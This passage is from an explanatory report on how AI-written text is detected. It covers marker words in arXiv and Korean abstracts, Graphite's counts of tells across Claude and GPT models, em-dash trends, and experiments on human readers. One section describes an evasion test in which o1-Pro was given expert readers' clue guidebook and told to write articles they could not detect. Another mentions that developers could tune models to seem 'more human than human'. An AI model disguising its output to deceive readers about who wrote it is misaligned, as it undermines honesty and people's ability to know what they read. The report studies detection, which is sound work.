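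| Value of the chatbot's advantages | Own draft, no detection | Chatbot draft, no detection | Own draft, edited | Chatbot draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | −2 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| 1.5 points | −2 | −2.5 | −4 | −3.5 |

The writer in the top row uses the chatbot whether or not there is detection. This writer's texts had 2 tells before chatbots existed, 4 after chatbots arrived, and none once detection began. Anyone counting the tells would think the writer had stopped using the chatbot.

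In the bottom row, detection makes the writer start using the chatbot. Without detection, the chatbot's extra tells outweighed its advantages. But if the writer has to clean up any draft, the chatbot's draft takes only slightly more work, so the writer chooses it for its better arguments. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that such writers can exist no matter how severe the penalty is. They also prove that detection can't increase a writer's chatbot use when editing is impossible, or when the suspicious attribute makes a text better, as polish does. Writers may add typos to hide polish, though.

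Detection can also lower quality. If tells are hard to remove, some writers do more of the work themselves and lose the chatbot's better arguments. This loss can outweigh the benefit of having fewer tells.

For every writer in the model, the suspicious attribute rises or stays the same when chatbots arrive, and falls or stays the same when detection begins. This follows almost directly from the assumptions that the chatbot's draft always has more of the attribute and that editing can only reduce it. Another assumption is that writers know exactly where the threshold is, which real writers seldom do.

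The researchers looked for the rise and fall in real papers by sampling 3,000 computer science abstracts a month from arXiv, from October 2014 to September 2025. They divided this period into nine overlapping three-year windows and, in each, chose the 100 words with the most improbable change in frequency between the first and second years. GPT-5.4-mini labeled each word as style or topic. A word counted as rising and falling if its frequency in the peak quarter was at least 1.5 times that in the first quarter, its frequency in the last quarter was at least 5% below the peak, and it didn't change direction too many times in between. They repeated the procedure five times, and the table gives the averages for four of the windows.

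| Window (October to September) | Style words among the 100 | Style words that rose and fell | Topic words that rose and fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 16.8 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| 2020–2023 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| 2021–2024 | 24.0 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| 2022–2025 | 55.4 | 26.4 | 9.2 |

A word that jumps one year often drops back the next by chance. If chance were the explanation, the earlier windows would contain many such style words too, but none had an average above 0.6. The result also held when the researchers required a 20% fall.

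The results for individual words are less reliable. In the paper's word list for one of the five trials, "underscores" counts as rising and falling, but "underscore" does not. "Showcasing" doesn't count either, although Geng and Trotta found that its use fell from April 2024.

### Why did the markers fall?

Jagadeesan and colleagues do not claim that detection caused the pattern, and they mention newer models as another possible cause. Changing research topics and human writers who pick up chatbot vocabulary could also affect the counts.

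Topics explain little of the excess. The excess words of the Covid years were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory", while those of 2024 were nearly all style words, two-thirds of them verbs. When Lee compared each Korean abstract from 2026 with the most similar older abstract in the same journal, the estimated minimum barely changed, from 33.0% to 34.1%. Counting only words that three language models all classified as style reduced it to 14.7%. Topics, or disagreement about what counts as style, may therefore affect the size of the excess, but a large part remains.

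People pick up words from chatbots. Lee cites work by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words like "delve" also became more common in spontaneous English speech after ChatGPT's release. This could account for some of the rise in papers, and Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this effect from direct use of chatbots. But it can't explain why a word would become less common.

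Lee has some evidence that direct use of chatbots matters more than writers picking up chatbot vocabulary. In 2026, 7.3% of Korean abstracts with a marker word that was becoming more common also contained a plain verb that had become rarer, compared with 12.7% of the other abstracts. If writers had picked up new words one by one, they should have kept using the old ones too. The pattern fits better with a chatbot rewriting the whole abstract, though a person who had adopted the whole style would also produce it.

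The remaining explanations for the decline are that authors deleted words known to be signs of machine text or that companies replaced their models. Geng and Trotta argue for the first because of the timing. The decline began in April 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, the model other researchers had credited, and a new model would have taken more time to affect papers. Authors could also remove the words easily. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four of them while revising abstracts, those words became much rarer but did not disappear.

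The timing argument is good for the few words that fell that spring, but it isn't conclusive because GPT-4o was not the only new model. Anthropic, for example, had released Claude 3 Haiku on March 13. The argument also doesn't apply to most of the words that fell later. "Additionally", "enhance" and "capabilities" are in Jagadeesan and colleagues' printed word lists for both of the last two windows. They had not met the test for rising and falling by September 2024, but they had by September 2025, when authors had had plenty of time to switch to newer models.

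"Together" is a useful test because it was never widely known as a chatbot word, so authors had no obvious reason to delete it in one year and restore it in another. A change of models explains both the drop and the recovery. The Korean data support this explanation. Lee had five models write 1,437 abstracts, and a Korean model from late 2024 used the markers that peaked in real abstracts that year. By 2026 those markers were becoming less common and others had replaced them.

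Authors probably started the decline of a few famous words, and new models probably caused most of the later turnover. Authors probably still edit, but they can delete only the words they recognize as signs of machine text. In the editing experiment described earlier, participants removed many em dashes but left almost every "exploring" and "understanding". Word counts from the models' own output are a more direct test of whether new models caused the later turnover.

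### Falling markers and rising use

The equation δ = m × (a − q) shows how a marker word's gap can shrink while chatbot use grows. Suppose chatbots process 20% of abstracts and put a certain word into 40% of them, while people use it in 10% of theirs. The gap is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points. A year later, chatbots process 40% of abstracts, but a new model uses the word in only 20% of them, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 points. The estimated minimum share of abstracts processed by chatbots has dropped by a third, although the actual share has doubled.

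Something similar happened in MDPI's abstracts. If the trend for "crucial" is extended to 2025, its gap shrinks from 6.0 points to 3.8. The gap for "enhance", calculated the same way, grows from 5.5 points to 8.1, so a researcher who tracked only "crucial" would have reported a decline. If chatbots caused both gaps, both are correct minimums, and only the higher one is informative.

One remedy is to choose the markers again each year, as *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) did for engineering abstracts. A group of six common words gave an excess of 13.3 points in 2024, and a new group of five gave 25.4 in 2025. "Enhance" and "address" were in both groups, but "offer", "demonstrate" and "insight" replaced "employ", "impact", "utilize" and "within". Lee's estimated minimum for Korean abstracts rose from 7.8% in 2024 to 20.6% in 2025 and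 33.0% in the first eight months of 2026, even as individual markers came into and fell out of use.

Estimates based on full papers have also risen. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), a follow-up by Kobak and two colleagues, lists an estimate that rose from 12% in 2023 to 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025 for papers from four publishers. According to Lee, the follow-up's own estimate is that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 contain chatbot vocabulary somewhere in the text. A chatbot didn't necessarily write those papers, since one edited paragraph may be enough to introduce such vocabulary.

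Geng and Trotta recommend counting very common words, because authors hardly notice them. "Is" and "are" have become less common in arXiv abstracts, and Geng and colleagues found the same for "the" and "of", which most of the models they tested use less than people do. An author who removes "delve" is unlikely to put back a missing "the". But these differences vary by model and can shrink when developers train new ones. If a future model used every word exactly as often as human authors do, the word counts would be the same even if chatbots wrote every abstract.

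## Tells counted across successive chatbot models

Marker words also rose and fell in papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Seven of eleven words that had more than doubled in frequency by 2024 had fallen below their original level by 2026. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) attributes the peak to a single generation of models. Alex Reinhart told WHYY that some patterns he had found in earlier versions of ChatGPT have since shrunk or disappeared. The direct way to check is to give old and new models the same writing task and count the tells in their unedited output.

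### How Graphite counts tells

The main comparison of this kind comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. Its September 2026 study, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), compared 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 model-written articles on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine models. The models worked from summaries of the human articles, according to *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study. An October 1 update, also titled *AI Tells* (Graphite, 2026), added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used 9,974 matched topics.

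Graphite counts a word, phrase or "frame" as a tell if it occurs at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones, after adjusting for the amount of text. A frame is a pattern with gaps of up to three words. For example, "why _ matters" covers both "why sleep matters" and "why the local climate matters". Graphite's published comparison includes only terms that appear in at least 250 articles in at least one collection, and frames that appear in at least 120.

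The highest ratios are still imprecise because they depend on very few human examples. Suppose a phrase appears once in each of 250 machine articles and twice in a human collection of the same size. The ratio is 125, but a third human example would lower it to 83. The number of tells also overstates the number of habits. "This matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" are three separate tells of Opus 5.5, though a reader would probably call them one habit.

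Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same fixed prompt, which did not ask for human-sounding prose or forbid known tells. The results therefore describe how the models write web articles by default, and a different prompt could produce different habits. They also compare the models with people who wrote before ChatGPT, who may have written differently from people today. Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters'*, advises some skepticism about the study because Graphite is a marketing company. But the agency has published the articles and its list of tells, so anyone can repeat the counts.

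### The em dash falls below the human rate

In October 2025, the Wikipedia guidance quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) said that chatbots used em dashes more often than nonprofessional writers in the same genre, and in places where people would more likely use commas, parentheses or colons. Even then, this depended on the model. *The Last Fingerprint* told twelve models to avoid Markdown formatting and found rates ranging from 0.0 em dashes per 1,000 words for Meta's Llama models to 9.1 for GPT-4.1. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) had two models rewrite the same scientific abstracts. Em dashes increased in 13 of 40 rewrites by GPT-5 and in none of the 40 by Llama 4 Maverick.

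By September 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic used far fewer em dashes than people do. In Graphite's articles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used them 88% less often than the human writers and 95% less often than GPT-5. These figures imply that GPT-5 used them about 2.4 times as often as the human writers. Claude Opus 5 was close to the human rate, at 2.92 per 1,000 words. Opus 5.5 used 0.015 per 1,000 words, or about one in 67,000.

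An em dash now suggests that a person, rather than one of these models, wrote the text. In a set of similar articles, half written by Astra and half by people, about 89 of every 100 em dashes would be in the articles written by people.

The rate also depends on what the model is writing. *AI写作特征减少* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, counted punctuation in replies from August and September 2026. The table compares Arena's figures for Claude with Graphite's.

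| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, web articles | Em dashes per 1,000 words, chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.92 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.015 | 0.8 |

Opus 5 used about five times as many em dashes in chat replies as in articles, so a reader who knew the model only from chat would have expected far too many in its articles. But the steep drop appears in both kinds of text, so Graphite's prompt can't fully explain it.

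Em dashes were still becoming more common in published writing while some models were using fewer of them. Brewster (2026) examined 1,276 essays from 143 publications on the newsletter platform Substack. The average top essay had about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and nearly five in the first months of 2026. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, reports that em dashes also increased in medRxiv preprints, medical papers posted before peer review. Neither count separates chatbot text from human text, and some writers still use older models. Readers' suspicions may also persist. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide.

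### Thousands of other tells remain

In the Claude series, Graphite counted 3,746 tells for Opus 4, 3,059 for Opus 4.6, 2,666 for Opus 5 and 2,548 for Opus 5.5. Most of the decline came before Opus 5.5, which has only 4% fewer tells than Opus 5. Astra has around 3,700, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of tells can stay about the same from one model to the next even when many of the tells change. Only 45% of the tells found in either Sol or Astra appear in both. If each model has about 3,700, they share roughly 2,300, so about 1,400 disappeared and another 1,400 replaced them. For example, "in addition" is 14 times as common in Sol's articles as in Astra's, but "need not" is 17 times as common in Astra's.

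The best-known tells have weakened the most. Graphite tracks 11 of them, including formulaic endings and words commonly associated with AI. Their combined strength in separating Claude's articles from human ones fell by 53% from Opus 4 to Opus 5.5. Astra uses well-known tells 29% less often than the human writers.

Graphite's third measure, word-distribution divergence, compares how often two collections use every single word, including the ordinary ones. A lower value means that the collections are more alike. Researchers often measure this kind of difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) does for essays revised by chatbots:

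D = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Here pᵢ is the share of all words in the human texts that are word i, and qᵢ is its share in the machine texts. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the human and machine texts have no words in common. Suppose writers could choose only between "show" and "demonstrate". If people choose "show" 75% of the time and a model chooses it 25% of the time, D is 0.19. If the model moves to 50%, D falls to 0.05.

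Values from different studies are not comparable, partly because short texts share fewer words. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, many single essays revised by GPT-5 mini scored above 0.7 against their first drafts. Graphite's figures, which come from thousands of articles combined, are much lower.

| Model | Divergence from human articles | Number of tells |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 2,666 |
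| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 2,548 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.101 | slightly fewer than Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | around 3,700 |

Claude's divergence from human writing fell by 19% in one version, while that of OpenAI's models rose by 8%. Astra diverges more than the much older GPT-4.1. Its articles contain fewer em dashes and uses of "delve" than human ones, but its vocabulary as a whole is further from human usage than that of any other model in the table.

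The number of tells can stay nearly the same while the divergence falls because the two measures weight words differently. Each tell counts once, whether the model uses it three times or a hundred times as often as people do. The Jensen–Shannon formula gives common words the most weight. If "the" makes up 6% of the words in human text and 5% in machine text, it adds about 0.0003 to D. A word that people use once per million words and a model uses 100 times per million adds only about 0.00005. A reader might spot the rare word immediately but would hardly notice the less frequent "the". Opus 5.5 can therefore use words more like people overall and still be easy to recognize by its favorite phrases.

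### Words

Opus 5.5 often uses adjectives that praise something without describing it. It uses "dependable" 23 times as often as the human writers do, "steady" 11 times as often and "thoughtful" nine times as often. "Dependable" and "steady" are also on Wikipedia's list of recent chatbot words, so they are probably not just a product of Graphite's prompt.

The new model also writes more about being useful. It uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. Opus 5 stressed its sincerity more, using "is genuinely" 26 times as often as its successor.

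Other companies' models have different tells. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often as people do, and it often uses formal transitions such as "furthermore". Across the nine models in the original study, 65% of the tells were each found in only one model family.

Software can use these differences to identify which chatbot wrote a text. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* describes a classifier that picked the correct model out of five 97% of the time. The task was harder in the study by Geng and colleagues, where the models rewrote existing abstracts and probably had less room for their own habits. In a smaller test described by Scientific American, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka measured the stylistic distance between texts about diabetes. The distance from a sample of ChatGPT's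 texts was 0.92 to the rest of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 to Gemini's.

### Sentence patterns

Chatbots have long tended to explain things by contrast, and newer models do so in new forms. Astra uses phrases for stating what something is not, such as "rather than" and "not simply", 12 times as often as human writers do. Graphite calls this corrective framing. Some longer patterns, including advice to do one thing "rather than" rely on another, are more than 100 times as common in Astra's prose as in human prose, according to Сизов.

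Claude Opus 5 often made comparisons of degree, using "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people did and "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often. Сизов reports that Opus 5.5 avoids the notorious "it's not X, it's Y" but still tends to write that something is more than X, it is Y. Graphite found one version of this pattern 98 times as often as in human articles. A reader or filter that looks only for the old wording would miss the new one, although it serves the same purpose.

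### Hedging

Astra qualifies its claims more than Opus 5.5, which uses more superlatives. "Not necessarily" is 17 times as common in Astra's articles as in Opus 5.5's, while "the most powerful" is 24 times as common in Opus 5.5's. Dellinger reports that "does not establish" is 275 times as common in Astra's text as in Claude's. These ratios compare one model with another, so they don't show how much either differs from human writing.

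Earlier models may have hedged less than people. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) summarizes previous research in which human texts had more "epistemic constructions", such as "might" and "should", which express how sure or committed a writer is. Astra could therefore reverse an older pattern, or it could hedge with expressions those researchers didn't count.

Claude may show less restraint in conversation than in Graphite's articles. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic add small caveats even when the right answer is a plain yes or no. In Horn's example, Opus 5.5 called a claim literally wrong but "a weaker version" of it plausible. This is one user's impression, but a model asked to judge someone's claim has more occasion to hedge than a model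 writing a web article.

### A test with The Economist's own articles

The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (July 2026) used a more polished human baseline. The newspaper had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its articles from summaries, without searching the web. It compared 1.2 million words in all. It also compared the machine texts with reporting from three American news organizations and excerpts from hit novels, to avoid mistaking its own quirks for general human habits.

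The results agree with Graphite's on several points. The models no longer use "delve", and they use "tapestry" less often. They overuse long words such as "significant" and "consequences", and nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion". ChatGPT and Claude use "not X but Y", "not only but also" and groups of three more often than the other models or the human writers. But AI also wrote the summaries, so some of this vocabulary may have come from them.

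The Economist found that Claude used more em dashes than the magazine's own writers, while Graphite found that Opus 5 used them at about the human rate. Both results can be right, because Graphite's baseline was ordinary web articles. The Economist also found that chatbots write long sentences, but in Arena's chat replies the average sentence was only 12.14 words for Opus 5 and 10.03 for Opus 5.5.

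The newspaper concludes that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update. Graphite's later figures support this for the recent Claude models but contradict it for Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

### Do developers remove tells on purpose?

OpenAI's best-known statement on the em dash came on November 14, 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that if users tell ChatGPT in their custom instructions to avoid em dashes, "it finally does what it's supposed to do". Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* reproduces the post, and Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that the company confirmed the change. The change applies only when users make that request. Graphite did not make it, so the change does not explain why Astra rarely uses em dashes by default.

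Companies have described other attempts to improve their models' style, including OpenAI's removal of the goblins. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, cite a September 2026 OpenAI note that uses side-by-side examples to address stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail in two GPT-6 models. They treat what release pages say about communication as design goals and selected demonstrations, and they found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They also report that the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced a model three days after its release with a version meant to repeat itself less, but kept the same name. Counts of tells therefore need to include the date as well as the model.

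Anthropic's public guidance for users of Claude Fable 5.1 criticizes "mannered prose", which uses metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. The tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces the instruction, which gives "a dial worth turning" as the mannered form of "a parameter worth varying". Users can also ask Claude to "remove all mannered prose". The guidance covers prompting and does not describe what Anthropic changed in training. Tabbit, which summarizes the guidance, warns against applying it to other Claude models.

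Still, Opus 5.5's prose is less mannered than Opus 5's. On Graphite's scale from 0 to 100 for mannered prose, Opus 5.5 scored 10.57 and Opus 5 scored 16.75, compared with 7.91 for Astra and 6.65 for the human writers. Claude Opus 5 assigned all of these scores, using a sample of 1,000 topics. It gave its own articles the worst score of the four, so it did not obviously favor itself, but it may recognize its own kind of metaphor more easily than another model's.

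We can only infer whether Anthropic set out to remove em dashes. Druck told Franzen he guesses that developers have "targeted evals", meaning tests for particular habits. The size of the drop supports his guess. Opus 5 had already reached the human rate, and a model that was merely learning to write more like people should have stayed near it, but Opus 5.5's rate fell almost to zero.

A broader change in style could also have contributed. In Arena's data, semicolons fell by 73% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and sentences became 17% shorter, which leaves fewer places for a dash. The change in sentence length is too small to explain a 95% drop in em dashes by itself. Human ratings are another possible cause. Juzek, who has studied raters' preferences for chatbot words, told The Economist that models learn from feedback to drop what people don't find impressive. If raters now distrust em dashes,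 training on their preferences could remove the dashes without any decision by the company.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, shows that removing a well-known tell need not make a model sound more natural. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 and other models the same 900 questions. Fable 5.1 had used 6.4 em dashes per reply, while Fable 5.2 used about one per 20 replies. Its answers were also more direct and 43% shorter. Yet Artificial Analysis estimated that Fable 5.2 would beat Fable 5.1 on naturalness in only 25% of comparisons. Anthropic had advertised clearer communication but has not said which change in training removed the dashes.

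## How well human readers spot machine text

Software can count thousands of tells in a new model's articles, but readers have to notice them unaided, and most experiments have found that they do this badly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written short self-descriptions. They were right 50–52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five readers whose majority vote misjudged only 1 of 300 articles.

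### Choosing the readers

The 300 articles came in five batches of 60. Half of each batch was published nonfiction from eight American newspapers, magazines and news services, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each published article, a model wrote a counterpart from the title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers saw the texts in random order, without titles, and did not know that the texts were paired. They labeled each text human or machine, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph, but were not told which answers were wrong.

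Five freelancers with different backgrounds judged the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the machine articles. One of them, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost always right. The other four had never used chatbots or had used them only for other kinds of work. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. This is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4.03.

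The researchers then looked for more people like the successful reader. They recruited ten freelancers who had professional experience in writing or editing and often used chatbots, and tested them on five articles that most of the original readers had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right. Four of those five then judged at least 54 of the 60 articles in the first batch correctly, and they joined the original reader as the study's "experts".

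The study shows that some people who often write with chatbots are excellent at spotting machine text, but not that most of them are, since half of the experienced candidates failed the first test. The experts' scores on the first batch also overstate their skill, because the researchers used those scores to decide whom to keep. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, since the researchers had already chosen the readers.

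### Plain, paraphrased and humanized articles

The table gives the results for each batch. The averages for single experts are calculated from the five readers' individual scores.

| Source of the machine articles | Caught by majority vote | Caught by the average expert | Human articles flagged by the average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 92.7% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
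| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 94.7% | 4.0% |
| o1-Pro | 96.7% | 79.3% | 3.3% |
| o1-Pro, humanized | 100% | 74.0% | 7.3% |

The majority vote never flagged a human article as machine-written. It was wrong only once, on an o1-Pro article about the search for a hidden planet in the outer solar system. The three experts who missed that article had looked mostly at vocabulary and sentence structure.

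Voting works well when readers make different mistakes. If each of five readers misses 7.3% of machine articles, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three miss the same article is

10 × 0.073³ × 0.927² + 5 × 0.073⁴ × 0.927 + 0.073⁵ ≈ 0.35%

Real mistakes are never fully independent, but these experts looked for different things. Only one noticed the recurring names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Another focused on whether quotations sounded natural.

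GPT-4o made the paraphrased batch by rewording its own articles one sentence at a time. The experts mentioned AI-favored vocabulary more often for these articles, in 88% of their correct explanations, compared with 69.8% for the plain ones. A model that rewrites its own text may add more of these words.

For the humanized batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they used and turned the lists into a guidebook. They gave o1-Pro the guidebook and sample articles, and told it to write articles that a reader with the guidebook could not detect. The experts became less confident and gave 15.1% of their judgments the lowest confidence rating. Four of them still caught 92.5% of the articles on average, while the fifth caught none.

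This attack was weaker than it could have been, because nobody revised the articles after learning which ones the experts had caught, or trained a model on the experts' verdicts. Fine-tuning may change a model's style more than a prompt does. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can make readers prefer a model's text to that of expert writers.

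Half of the articles were machine-written, which also makes the experts look more useful than they would be in a collection with few machine texts. Over all five batches, the average expert caught 86.9% of the machine articles and flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If only 2% of articles were machine-written, 24% of the articles such an expert flagged would be by a machine. The majority vote did much better and flagged none of the 150 human articles, but that sample is too small to establish a very low false positive rate. The true rate could still be as high as 2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), in which case about half of the articles flagged in the same collection would be human.

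The vote is also slow and fairly expensive. The experts read 8 to 12 articles an hour and cost $2.82 per judgment, so five judgments of one article cost about $14.

### Which clues were useful

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the experts' 1,500 explanations by the clues they mentioned. Most explanations mentioned more than one clue, and the table lists the ten most common.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What suggested a machine |
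|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Favored words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", groups of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No errors, few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe ideas, no humor or surprises |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every source speaks in the same formal way |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, irrelevant detail |
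| Formatting | 15.0% | Uniform headings, lists and paragraphs |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | Optimistic summaries |
| Formality | 12.3% | No slang, contractions or filler words |
| Names and titles | 11.7% | The same invented names, "Dr." for everyone |

These figures include wrong judgments, so a common clue is not necessarily a good one. Experts cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human article, usually because its author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". Relying too much on sentence structure also led to false positives. Under grammar, these readers took dashes as a sign of a human author, though dashes later became associated with machine text. Wikipedia's editors do not treat perfect grammar as a sign of machine text.

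One expert misjudged most of the plain o1-Pro articles by relying on formality as a clue. This reader had caught at least 86.7% of the machine articles in each of the first three batches but caught only 16.7% of the plain o1-Pro articles. o1-Pro often used contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", which the reader took as signs of a human writer. The reader mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the Claude and paraphrased batches, but in 66.7% of those for o1-Pro and 83.3% of those for humanized o1-Pro.

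The other experts relied less on vocabulary once o1-Pro was told to avoid the favored words. Vocabulary came up in 57.1% of the correct explanations for plain o1-Pro articles and 42.3% for humanized ones. With o1-Pro, the experts also looked more for signs of a human author. For instance, journalists use "says" repeatedly, while the models switched to verbs like "notes" and "explains". The humanized articles named more real people but gave them titles such as "Dr." or "Prof." much more often than journalists do.

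Some clues are harder for a model to remove than others. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, had 19 people who study or work with language models judge texts in their native languages. The readers found human texts more concrete, with specific numbers, names and dates, and richer in cultural detail. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and sentiment. When the researchers described such differences in the prompt, new machine texts closed the gap fully or partly in more than half of the cases, but the models still struggled with cultural detail and variety.

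Together, the two studies suggest that a model's favorite words are the quickest clue for a reader who knows the model, but a poor one when the model is new or the text has been disguised. Sameness across a whole text, such as quotations that all sound alike, seems harder to remove. Informality is the least useful sign of a human author, because a model can imitate it with a few contractions.

### Why most readers do worse

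Experience with chatbots explains part of the difference. The four weak readers in the first batch took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words chatbots overuse. The weak readers also attributed neutral prose to machines and expected chatbots to make more grammatical errors than people.

Professional knowledge of a subject or of teaching does not replace this experience. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which 63 university lecturers tried to tell AI from human academic texts in German. They correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

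Inexperienced readers also tend to make the same wrong assumptions about machine text. Jeffrey Hancock, who co-wrote a paper on these assumptions, told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that developers could exploit them by optimizing a model's language to seem "more human than human".

Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Readers in the study by Wang and colleagues were right 87.6% of the time on average across nine languages, but most datasets had only one reader and the results varied widely. In Vietnamese, accuracy was 80.3% for news and 50.7% for Wikipedia articles. The researchers suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because they have learned from so much of it. In Arabic, accuracy was at least 92.7% for two sets of news articles and 50.1% for tweets, which give a reader very little evidence.

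Short texts are not always harder to identify, however. In an earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues list, 203 people correctly judged whether a person or GPT-3.5 had written a text 78% of the time for social media comments, but only 57% for news. GPT-3.5's default style is probably closer to a news report than to a casual comment.

Most of Wang and colleagues' tests showed a human text and a machine text side by side, which is easier than judging one text alone. In the standard model of such choices, a reader's impressions of human and machine texts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centers d standard deviations apart. The expected scores are

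single text: Φ(d/2)

pair: Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A reader who is right about 80% of single texts has a d of 1.68 and should be right about 88% of pairs. In this model, judging pairs instead of single texts raises accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points. The reader of Russian scored 80% on single academic summaries and 100% on pairs of news articles, so the type of text probably also explains much of that 20-point gap.

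Ordinary readers seem to have difficulty spotting machine-written fiction. The Star reported in *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) that nearly 2,000 people in a study by Villanova University researchers could not tell human short stories from ChatGPT's. According to the abstract of *Bot or not*, each of the 1,498 participants in the study's first experiment read a single story, so they had nothing to compare it with.

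The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test with eight stories of about 350 words each. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers could not reliably identify the AI stories. Lawrence (2025) is certain that people would win if readers compared 20,000-word novellas, but he could not get enough participants to test this.

Readers have much less difficulty spotting machine text when they judge arguments, but they still make mistakes. *A moral Turing test* (2026) asked people whether a person or a model had written justifications for moral and other choices. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

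Some findings that readers cannot recognize machine text are weaker than they sound. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reached this conclusion from 2,318 judgments of news fragments by 1,054 people. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if all fragments appeared equally often, only about 46 judgments were of human text, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart.

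All of these tests use texts that are wholly human or wholly machine-made. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), by contrast, every writer could use the same chatbot, but the researchers warned some of them that detection software would check their text. Judges then chose the text that seemed human. The researchers attribute differences in these choices to other cues in the writing, not to whether a writer had used AI.

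### Teaching readers and keeping them up to date

Early attempts at training had little success. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, training raised accuracy on GPT-3's text only to about 55%. Feedback seems to work better than instruction alone. Readers who are told after each text whether they were right become more accurate, and their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. Without feedback, readers can make the most errors when they feel surest. Wang and colleagues also report that readers did better after seeing a few labeled examples, though these readers were already experienced.

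The evidence that training helps is stronger for pictures than for text. Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) reports that a 30-minute session on typical flaws improved the accuracy of US intelligence analysts, who started at 73%.

Practice may also tire people. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30. But their figures are inconsistent. They say each participant judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, over twice the number they report. Because so few of the texts were written by humans, a reader could also become more accurate by answering "machine" more often.

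One new model can make what readers have learned out of date. OpenAI released o1 while Russell and colleagues were running their experiments, and none of the experts had used it. One expert's detection rate then fell to 16.7%, from 93.3% in the previous batch. The experts also lost invented names as a clue, because o1-Pro usually named real people.

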